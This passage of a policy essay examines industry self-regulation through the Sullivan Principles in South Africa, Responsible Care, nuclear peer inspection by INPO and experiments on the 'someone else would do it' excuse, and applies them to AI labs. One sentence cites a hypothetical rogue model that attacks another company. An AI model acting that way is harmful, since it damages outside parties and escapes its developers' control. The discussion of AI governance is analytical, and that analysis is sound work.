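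Sullivan had stopped relying on example by the early 1980s. In a letter to a member of Congress, Sullivan (1985) asked for a law making the principles mandatory for every American company in South Africa, with penalties such as the loss of government contracts. He also wanted it to cover foreign companies that did business in both countries. GM and Ford had opposed an earlier bill of this kind, although a company that pays to meet a standard often has reason to want the same rule for its rivals. They objected partly because the bill would also have banned new investment. In 1986 Congress wrote the principles into the Anti-Apartheid Act, which it passed over President Reagan's veto.

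### From canteens to apartheid itself

Sullivan widened the code four times between 1978 and 1984. In 1979 he asked companies to accept Black workers' right to join unions. The November 1984 version committed signatories to "support the ending of all apartheid laws", to influence other companies, and to support Black workers' freedom to move to where the jobs were.

The signatories accepted these duties unanimously that December, although in 1978 they had agreed that they could not transform South African society and would have serious problems if they tried. The campaign for divestment was now growing quickly. An executive who helped draft the duties said the political atmosphere had probably made them easier to accept, according to Multinational Monitor.

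Seidman thinks the code became stricter because activists never accepted it. Each time they rejected the latest version, companies needed a stronger one to show investors. So activists who refused to cooperate with the code may have done as much to improve it as the companies that took part.

### The dispute over leaving

Defenders of staying predicted that if American companies left, their factories would keep running under owners who cared less about the workers. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, described a local manager who had just raised his company's grade from the lowest to the highest. The next day, the American parent announced that it had sold the business. The new owners told the manager to stop running it as a charity. The Heritage Foundation's *An Investment Strategy to Undermine Apartheid* argued that withdrawal would also slow workplace reform and weaken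 Black unions.

Some Black workers also wanted the companies to stay. One wrote to Sullivan in 1983 that they saw the principles as "a ray of sunshine". But by 1985 the main non-racial union movement supported full withdrawal, although it expected its members to lose jobs.

Critics of staying thought the companies' economic role mattered far more than how they treated their workers. American firms controlled about 33% of South Africa's market for vehicles, 44% for petroleum products and 70% for computers, according to Schmidt. They paid taxes to the government and supplied technology that helped it withstand sanctions. A 1980 law also let the government require important factories to cooperate with the army during unrest and forbid them to tell their parent companies. A company that obeyed could end up helping to suppress protests by workers it otherwise treated well.

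The code also made staying look respectable. Bishop Desmond Tutu told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable", and FOSATU, a federation of mainly Black unions, called the code camouflage for employers. According to the African Activist Archive, the American critic Franklin Williams said that no American company had challenged apartheid's core by hiring Africans from outside the areas where the law allowed them to work.

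Schmidt sees the code as protection against divestment, and the universities' behaviour supports her, since a good grade gave them a reason to keep their shares. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* agrees that the code did little against apartheid but credits workers with turning it to their advantage. The two accounts are compatible, because the code could protect companies from investors in America while exposing them to union demands in South Africa. But the protection from investors affected far more money than the union demands did, and unions could use the code only where they were already strong enough to organise a boycott or strike.

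### Sullivan's deadline

In May 1985, Sullivan announced that he would call on American companies to leave South Africa if it did not abolish apartheid within two years. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*US adopts wait-and-see attitude on South Africa reform*) that he would also ask for a complete trade embargo. Meanwhile, he asked activists to put their campaigns for immediate divestment "on hold".

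He later set the date as 31 May 1987. In late 1986 he said that managers of $50 billion in pension funds, school funds and other investments had committed to back him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*. The South African government refused him a visa.

The Winston-Salem Chronicle (January 1987) described Sullivan losing sleep over what would do the most good, or the least harm. On 3 June 1987, three days after the deadline, he called on the remaining companies to leave within nine months. He said that he had agonised over what would happen to Black workers, but that the "main pillars of apartheid still remain" (Los Angeles Times, *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*).

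Sullivan's deadline set a different test from the annual grades. Under the grades, a company could nearly always report some progress, such as a new classroom or a few more trainees, and treat it as a reason to stay another year. The deadline's condition concerned apartheid itself, so companies could not satisfy it however much they spent. It was also easy to check, because anyone could see whether the racial laws were still in force.

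Setting the date early also made it harder for Sullivan to change his mind. The danger to workers' jobs was a good argument for staying in both 1977 and 1987, so if he had decided afresh each year, he could have kept choosing to stay. Once he had publicly named a date and asked investors to act on it, he would have lost much of his credibility by letting it pass.

By setting the deadline, Sullivan asked opponents of apartheid to wait two more years, after eight in which the code had barely affected the political system. The deadline also bound only him. A council of 104 chief executives rejected his call to leave and said they would continue with the principles without him. More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous 18 months, so it is difficult to say how many left because of him. But the companies that stayed could no longer claim his support.

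### What happened when companies left

In October 1986, while Sullivan was still a director, GM announced that it was leaving South Africa. Its chairman, Roger Smith, said the business was losing money and that progress towards ending apartheid had been disappointing, according to the University Daily Kansan's *General Motors announces sale of its South African operations* (1986). GM sold the business to its local managers. The new company, Delta, kept licensing and other links with GM, which a union complained about in a statement in Against the Current (1987).

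GM had not settled the terms with its workers, who went on strike for severance pay, a payout from their pension fund and two seats on the new board. After three weeks, management threatened to dismiss anyone who did not return, and most went back without winning their main demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Walkout Ended in South Africa*. Police with whips had clashed with strikers outside the gates the day before.

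Many companies left the way GM did. *The South African economic elite and ownership changes in foreign multinationals' assets* (Barnard and Luiz, 2024) finds that departing multinationals often sold to the local economic elite and kept supporting the buyers, partly to make sure they got paid. The Investor Responsibility Research Center, a research group in Washington, found that the departures had little effect on the economy but serious consequences for Black employees. South African History Online's *Blacks Are The Losers As US Companies Pull Out* reports that the new owners often cut back, community programmes lost money, and white South Africans gained more economic power. Some of the groups that lost funding had been campaigning against apartheid.

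The defenders of staying were therefore largely right about the new owners. But much of the harm came from how the companies left. Ford negotiated to transfer a major part of its 42% stake in its South African business to a trust for its mostly Black workforce, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford negotiating to sell South African operations*. Unions wanted departing companies to leave their assets or the proceeds to the oppressed population and to negotiate over any fund they set up. Sullivan asked companies to sell to buyers who would promote equal opportunity, but he could not make them. A company that signed a licence agreement with a local buyer could keep supplying the technology that critics objected to while ending the social spending that defenders valued.

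South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994. Sanctions, the departure of foreign companies, the uprising at home and the end of the Cold War probably all added to the pressure on the government. Nobody can isolate the effect of Sullivan's call, and apartheid's end does not by itself show that leaving in 1977 would have worked better than staying.

### The four questions

The signatories gave up a substantial amount of money and some management time. Huber cites a newspaper report that American companies spent more than 5% of their South African operating earnings on social programmes in one year. But they stayed in the South African market and kept paying taxes to the government, which were the things their critics most wanted them to stop doing.

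More than 130 other American companies joined the original twelve, and all but one of the signatories that reported in 1983 said they had desegregated. There is little evidence that South African companies followed. About 33,000 people still worked for American companies outside the code in 1984, and when the State Department pressed such companies to sign, only five did.

The threat of divestment better explains why companies signed the code than the example of the first signatories does. Strikes, a shortage of skilled workers and the uprisings explain most of the changes in South African law. The code's clearest independent contribution was to give unions like the one at Colgate a written promise they could use.

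In 1977 the Sullivan Principles required signatories to desegregate their toilets, and by 1984 they required them to oppose every apartheid law, but many managers concentrated on whatever earned a good grade. Sullivan himself gave up on withdrawal when no company would leave, then called for it again when apartheid outlasted the deadline he had set.

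## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

In December 1984, gas leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in the chemical industry's worst accident. Five years earlier, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down. After each accident, companies in the industry set out to raise one another's safety standards. The chemical companies relied on promises and self-assessment, while the nuclear companies inspected one another and were backed by a federal regulator.

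### What the chemical companies promised

Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, launched its own version in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, and they had reason to worry about their reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

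A company had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to the association. This meant accepting ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, in areas such as pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning with neighbours. The codes set out practices without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure, so a company could have complied by making a small cut in harmless waste.

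Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was partly responsible for the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far rivals may punish each other.

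### Whether members became cleaner and safer

Optimists expected the programme to work without penalties, because executives would embarrass laggards at meetings and engineers would share good methods. Pessimists expected heavy polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do little. King and Lenox tested these predictions using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987.

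King and Lenox's data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. The other firms were the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

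King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, and that members did not improve faster than non-members. In some of their models, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that membership did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

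The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it. If so, it raised standards mostly among companies that had not joined. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

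Companies chose whether to join the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using factors that predicted whether a firm would join but should not otherwise have affected its pollution, such as whether it had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of average cuts.

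The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* defines an accident as one that kills somebody or hospitalizes at least three people. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership probably prevented accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

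A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company itself, while emissions mostly harm its neighbours. An explosion kills a company's own workers and stops its production, so most companies will use a good method of preventing one if somebody shows it to them. Responsible Care could teach companies to do what was already in their interest, but it could not make them do anything else.

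### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island said the nuclear industry had to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

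After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review.

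INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. Companies with weak plants often received help, including staff on loan from other utilities. At dinner that evening, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

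The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged more for plants with poor grades and required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. Federal law gave utilities another financial interest in each other's safety. As Reddy explains in a newsletter on insurance and AI, every reactor operator has to contribute to the damages if another operator has a major accident.

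The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backed INPO. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant.

### A failing plant that kept running

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best case for judging how much peer pressure achieved without the regulator. According to the oil spill commission, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) found pervasive problems there starting in December 1984, its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut the plant, and several executives then lost their jobs.

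INPO's president, Zack Pate, described a slower process in a letter to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC for the company. INPO had given Peach Bottom its lowest grade after an inspection in December 1985. Pate repeatedly warned the chief executive, but the company's managers were defensive. The insurer had arranged to receive INPO's reports, and the NRC also criticised the plant in June 1986. No shutdown followed, and INPO raised the grade to a 4 that autumn.

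In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to management about what they saw, without success, then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

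INPO's inspectors had criticised standards at the plant for two years, but only people who were present on every shift exposed the worst problems. This supports Amodei's case for evaluators who work inside a lab. But the engineers' complaints achieved nothing until they reached somebody who could close the plant. INPO's criticism of the company's leadership helped to force the executives out only after that.

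### What the nuclear safety record shows

By 2010 American reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reports that the industry's rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission thought INPO had helped. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

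These comparisons are only of before and after, because every utility joined INPO and there are no non-members to compare with, as there were in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Safer plants were also more profitable, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement needed pressure. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

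The nuclear industry also had a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin layer of steel. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost. By then, INPO had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years.

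### Which differences matter

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. That gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it also tempts each one to leave the effort to the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an industry has ten firms and a disaster at any of them costs every firm $20 million. A precaution costs a firm $5 million and lowers its own chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. The precaution is worth $20 million to the industry but only $2 million to the firm that pays for it. Each firm therefore saves a net $3 million by skipping the precaution, though it wants the other nine to take it.

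A penalty of more than $3 million would remove the temptation. If half of the offenders escape detection, the penalty has to exceed $6 million. If a careful firm also loses $4 million of sales to its rivals, the penalty has to exceed $14 million.

| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Does one company's accident hurt all? | Yes, through public opinion and the threat of new rules | Yes, and the others must also help pay for the damage |
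| Can a poor performer hide among members? | Yes, because it assesses itself | Not from the other chief executives or the insurer, though the public cannot see its grade |
| Can anyone punish it? | The association could expel it but had not expelled anyone | The insurer can charge more, and the NRC can close the plant |
| Do members compete for the same customers? | Often | Much less, because of government regulation |

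One company's accident hurt the others in both industries, so a shared reputation cannot explain why INPO did better. The other three differences all favoured nuclear power, and two industries are too few to separate their effects. Peach Bottom provides a little evidence about which ones mattered, because the plant did not improve enough until the NRC closed it, even though the company's peers could see its grade and competition was weak.

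Offshore oil provides similar evidence. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of workers in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. American regulators had relied on standards from the industry's trade association, which was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative said these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. The White House accord has a similar weakness.

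INPO's position is less secure than it was. Membership is voluntary, and Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join later. A start-up that has never run a reactor has not yet seen the effort of membership reduce its shutdowns.

### Where AI companies stand

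An accident at one AI company does not yet hurt the others the way Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of a rogue model that attacks another company without harming the model's developer or users. The developer's customers would have little reason to leave, and its rivals' customers would have even less. A large enough catastrophe would probably change this, but any standards that followed would come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

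Insurers could give AI companies a common interest in safety, as they did for nuclear utilities. So far, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they are mostly excluding AI risks from their policies instead of setting standards for covering them. A company that can't get coverage can't earn lower premiums by being careful.

Poor performers can hide quite easily. Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) similarly argues that without outside assurance, the minimum standard rests on "developer-made promises". King and Lenox could at least check the chemical companies against legally required emissions reports. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may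 eventually provide comparable information about those two companies.

Hardly anyone can punish a lab for having a weak standard. California can fine a lab for breaking its own safety framework, but the lab writes the framework. The industry's joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, included every major American lab except xAI in April 2026. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. In these respects it is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO.

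The biggest difference between AI companies and nuclear utilities is that AI companies compete directly for customers. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, blames this competition for what he sees as a race to the bottom on safety. Labs also have research secrets, which make them reluctant to let rivals' engineers inspect them the way INPO's members inspect one another.

Competing firms can regulate themselves if membership is compulsory. Thomas's model is FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, which governs more than 3,000 competing firms. It writes rules subject to government approval, and it can fine a firm or bar it from the business. He wants Congress to give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers under a new federal agency. This would add the penalties that Responsible Care lacked, though the labs would have a large say in the rules.

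Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful about voluntary bodies. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that such bodies can reduce AI risks by using the companies' own expertise. The accident results from Responsible Care support this argument when a safeguard also benefits the company that adopts it. The pollution results are a better guide to safeguards that mainly protect outsiders.

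### The four questions

The leading chemical companies gave up little independence, since they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The nuclear utilities gave up more, letting engineers from other companies search their plants for faults. In 2010 they also paid for INPO's $99 million budget, a little under $1 million per reactor, though they recovered some of that money by running their plants more reliably.

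Other chemical companies probably had fewer accidents after joining Responsible Care, but they did not cut their pollution faster. INPO did help change nuclear utilities, which had been isolated from each other. Their executives came to know about each other's worst plants and sent staff to help repair them.

Public pressure and more efficient production explain much of the fall in chemical pollution. In nuclear power, the NRC's rules and the operators' growing experience account for an unknown share of the improvement. At Peach Bottom, the NRC's order brought changes that INPO's warnings had not.

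If Gamper-Rabindran and Finger are right about pollution, joining Responsible Care lowered some members' standards, perhaps because the programme's good name protected them from criticism. The programme became stricter in 2005, when it began requiring every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. That research relied on emissions figures that the law required companies to publish.

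## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

In a laboratory, economists can give some people competitors and others none, then compare what they do. Nobody can rerun an industry's history without its competitors to make the same comparison. Economists can also test the excuse that someone else would do it, which American companies in South Africa used when they said worse owners would run their factories if they left.

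### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people to choose between money and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants who decided alone could take €10 and have the mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. About 46% took the money. Laboratories had bred the mice for research, no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved many of them.

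Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes how other participants bargained in pairs. A buyer and a seller could agree on a price of up to €20, and the buyer kept what was left. If they traded, the mouse died. Of these sellers, 72% were willing to trade. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

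Within three months, Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called this claim unfounded and argued that the results pointed the opposite way. One problem is that people deciding alone chose once, while traders had several rounds in which to give in. When economists later had people make both kinds of decision repeatedly, the gap between the two groups disappeared. Prices also fell in the larger market, but sellers who outnumber buyers will undercut one another whatever their moral views.

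The experiment is also weak evidence about the replacement excuse. A seller facing a single buyer could save the mouse by refusing, yet 72% were willing to sell. The excuse therefore can't explain why people in pairs were more willing to trade. Another seller could step in only in the larger market, where the share willing to sell was just four points higher.

### Groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, removed the bargaining and changed only whether one person's refusal was enough to save a mouse. Of their 252 participants, 124 each decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group chose. If even one person in a group took the money, all eight mice died.

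A repeat of the experiment involved 241 people and a charity for children with cancer. Participants acting alone chose between keeping €10 and donating €15. Participants in groups of eight each chose whether to give up their €10, and the charity received €120 only if all eight did.

| | Deciding alone | In a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Took €10 and let the mice die | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Kept €10 instead of donating | 39.7% | 58.3% |
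| Kept €10 when asked a second time | Almost unchanged | 70.8% |

No group saved its mice or its donation, mainly because it took only one member accepting the money for the whole group to fail. If people in groups had behaved as people did alone, with 46% taking the money, over 99% of groups would still have contained at least one person who took it. The same arithmetic applies to AI if any one of several labs can cause a catastrophe.

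The rule also changed what people chose. Suppose somebody would need at least €*C* to accept the death of eight mice, and believes that the other seven members will all refuse with probability *p*. Refusing costs this person €10 for certain but saves the mice only with probability *p*. A person who cares only about consequences therefore takes the money if

*p* × *C* ≤ 10

If *C* is €40, this person would refuse when deciding alone. In a group, they take the money once *p* falls to 25%. Even if each of the seven others has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is only 21%. People who expect others to reason this way have even less reason to refuse.

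Falk and colleagues estimated that participants valued the lives of eight mice at about €71 on average, and that only 9% would have killed them for €10 if they alone had decided. These estimates assume that how much people care about mice is unrelated to what they expect others to do. If that is roughly right, most people in these groups disliked the killing of the mice, which happened in every group. About 18% of participants who were certain their choice made no difference still refused the money.

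### Whether a norm weakens the excuse

If people use the excuse that someone else would do it only where the rules are unclear, a careful company could weaken the excuse by helping to establish a norm. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people use it this way, in a series of experiments where another participant might step in when somebody turned down a profitable but harmful deal. An earlier version (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm already marked the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so. The 2023 version claimed only that the data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

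Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) found that a norm may not be enough to restrain people. According to a summary from the University of Bologna, they compared markets where each person could trade only one unit with markets where people could trade several. The one-unit limit makes replacement harder, because a competitor who has already traded can't take over a deal that someone else refuses. When people could trade several units, moral restraint disappeared completely, mainly because of the replacement excuse. Danzer and Holzmann (2025) note in *Excuse My Behavior* that participants in this experiment agreed with a norm against such behaviour but broke it anyway.

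The two results may differ because people can approve of a norm without expecting competitors to follow it, and an industry norm needs both the approval and the expectation. AI companies are also more like the traders who could handle several units, since a lab with enough chips can serve customers that a more careful rival turns away.

Danzer and Holzmann tested the excuse outside the laboratory, in a survey of 2,369 people in Germany. Participants chose between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. Depending on their choice, some either received the money saved or had a donation made to cut emissions. The share choosing to fly rose by 5.5 percentage points when people were reminded that someone else might take the flight if they didn't. The effect on buying an ordinary cotton shirt was about as large but less certain, and the effect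 on buying apples from New Zealand was not statistically significant. Telling people that an unused seat or unsold product might go to waste had a larger effect on all three choices.

Some participants heard only that the products were available and that other customers could buy them. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports that adding the excuse that someone else would buy them had no significant further effect. The excuse may therefore influence people mainly by making them notice that they are replaceable.

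### Whether competition makes people behave worse

Competition can also tempt people who can't use the excuse that someone else would do it, for instance by rewarding whoever cheats. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs with about 400 people in each, 18,123 in total. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, they competed at a computer task and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

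Huber and colleagues found that competition made behaviour slightly worse, by an average of 0.085 standard deviations, with a plausible range for that average of 0.022 to 0.147. The effect is therefore probably real but small. Ranked by behaviour among 100 people who weren't competing, an average participant under competition would come about 47th from the bottom. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

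The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Eight designs showed at least suggestive evidence of harm, two of improvement, and 35 of neither. The true effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If they follow a normal distribution, competition improves behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, including the one with mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

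Markets can also sustain a higher standard. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, firms could pay more to make a product that harmed nobody, and consumers could see which product they were buying. About 45% of the products traded were the harmless kind, even after participants had gained experience, whereas standard economic theory predicts that only the cheaper, harmful product will sell. This supports Amodei's hope that a careful company can find customers, though only for harms that customers can see.

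### Whether refusing really changes nothing

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one villager's bowl, each obviously does harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim to have made no difference, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny harm as a fraction of the total harm, however hard it is to notice.

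The bean example does not fully refute the excuse that someone else would do it. A bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers 100 more beans, but if someone else immediately takes the place of a person who refuses, the total harm may not change. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover largely did, then has to ask what else refusing would change, such as how other people behave.

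If you refuse to do something harmful, someone else is seldom certain to replace you, and your replacement would seldom do the same amount of harm. Let *H* be the harm you would do, *q* the chance that someone replaces you, and *h* the harm that person would do. On average, refusing then prevents *H* − *qh*. If *q* is 90% and your replacement would do the same harm, refusing prevents 10% of *H*. If your replacement is less capable and would do 80% as much, refusing prevents 28%. If your replacement is more reckless and would do 120% as much, refusing increases the expected harm by 8%.

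The last case is the careful lab's argument, which arms exporters also use. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, who as Britain's foreign secretary in 2016 opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia on the grounds that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples. Falk and colleagues consider this argument more refined than the plain excuse because it claims a benefit from taking part, but they suspect that such claims are often just excuses. The claim depends on *q* and *h*, and the person making it usually has an interest in overestimating both.

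Even a true excuse may not justify the act. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

Holzmann ran an experimental market in which a second buyer could buy a polluting product that the first buyer had declined. Total emissions were higher than in a market with only one buyer, mostly because second buyers took what first buyers had left. There was little sign that first buyers bought more because they expected to be replaced. Replacement can therefore undo one person's restraint even when hardly anyone uses it as an excuse.

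The shared market also reduced support for a carbon price by about five percentage points when the revenue went to the state, but not significantly when it went to participants or environmental projects. Restraint achieves least in markets like this, so a common rule would be most useful there. But people in them may be slightly less willing to vote for one.

### Whether people overstate how replaceable they are

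Participants in the groups of eight underestimated how replaceable they were. Given how many people kept the money in the first round of the charity experiment, the chance that seven others would all donate was about 0.2%, but participants thought it was far higher. Another 87 people who had nothing to gain from the choice made similar guesses, so the error was probably not just wishful thinking. After seeing their group fail, participants lowered their estimates, and more of them kept the money.

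Holzmann found that people erred in the other direction, overestimating the share of others who chose the high-emission product by 11 to 23 percentage points. Traders in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues also came to underestimate how moral others were.

People can make both mistakes at once, thinking too badly of each competitor while failing to see how quickly the odds of all of them behaving well fall as their number grows. The leaders of an AI lab could likewise exaggerate how reckless their rivals are and overestimate what their own restraint achieves. A fairer view of their rivals would make them less willing to race, but recognizing how little their restraint achieves might make them more willing.

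### From ten euros to an AI company

These experiments involve small sums and anonymous strangers and last only a session or two, whereas a lab is deciding about billions of dollars and a reputation that lasts for years. The money could make the temptation stronger, while employees, journalists and courts could make a company more careful. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

The experiments also leave out most of the ways in which a careful lab hopes to influence others. Members of a group of eight could not publish a safeguard, recruit each other's staff or ask for a law. They also could not tell themselves that the €10 would help them save more mice later, the kind of reasoning behind the effectiveness trap. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to being replaceable than of how a company would behave.

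### The four questions

One version of the charity experiment more closely resembles leading by example. Falk and colleagues put 240 people in 30 groups of eight and had the members of each group decide one after another, knowing what earlier members had chosen. As before, if anyone kept the money, the whole donation was lost.

The first person in each group could give up €10 to keep a €120 donation possible, and 17 of the 30 made this small sacrifice.

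Only two of those 17 donations survived. About a quarter of later members kept the money while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% once someone had destroyed it.

Later members who found the donation intact may have cooperated because of better odds rather than the good example. Each could protect €120, compared with €15 for someone deciding alone, and needed fewer people to cooperate afterwards.

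The first movers quickly lowered their own standard. On average, they had estimated a 31% chance that everyone after them would cooperate, but this happened for 12% of those who gave up the money. When the same groups played again in the same order, the number of first movers who kept the money rose from 13 to 23.

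## Employees who stay to have influence

James Thomson worked on East Asian policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States went from advising South Vietnam's army to fighting the war itself. He came to doubt the war, as did several of his colleagues, most of whom kept their jobs. After leaving for Harvard, he tried to explain in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) why their doubts had made so little difference.

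### Doubters in the Johnson administration

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset is his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. Colleagues can damage it just by whispering that he is losing it, so he gives way on one issue to keep his influence for the next. Resigning looks wasteful, because someone who stays may still prevent a few bad things. In this "effectiveness trap", each silence is reasonable by itself, but there is always a later issue to save one's influence for.

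Speaking up did not necessarily get a doubter out of the trap. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began objecting to the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to make his case every so often, but the escalation went on. Thomson assumes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Colleagues who know what a dissenter will say can listen politely and discount it in advance.

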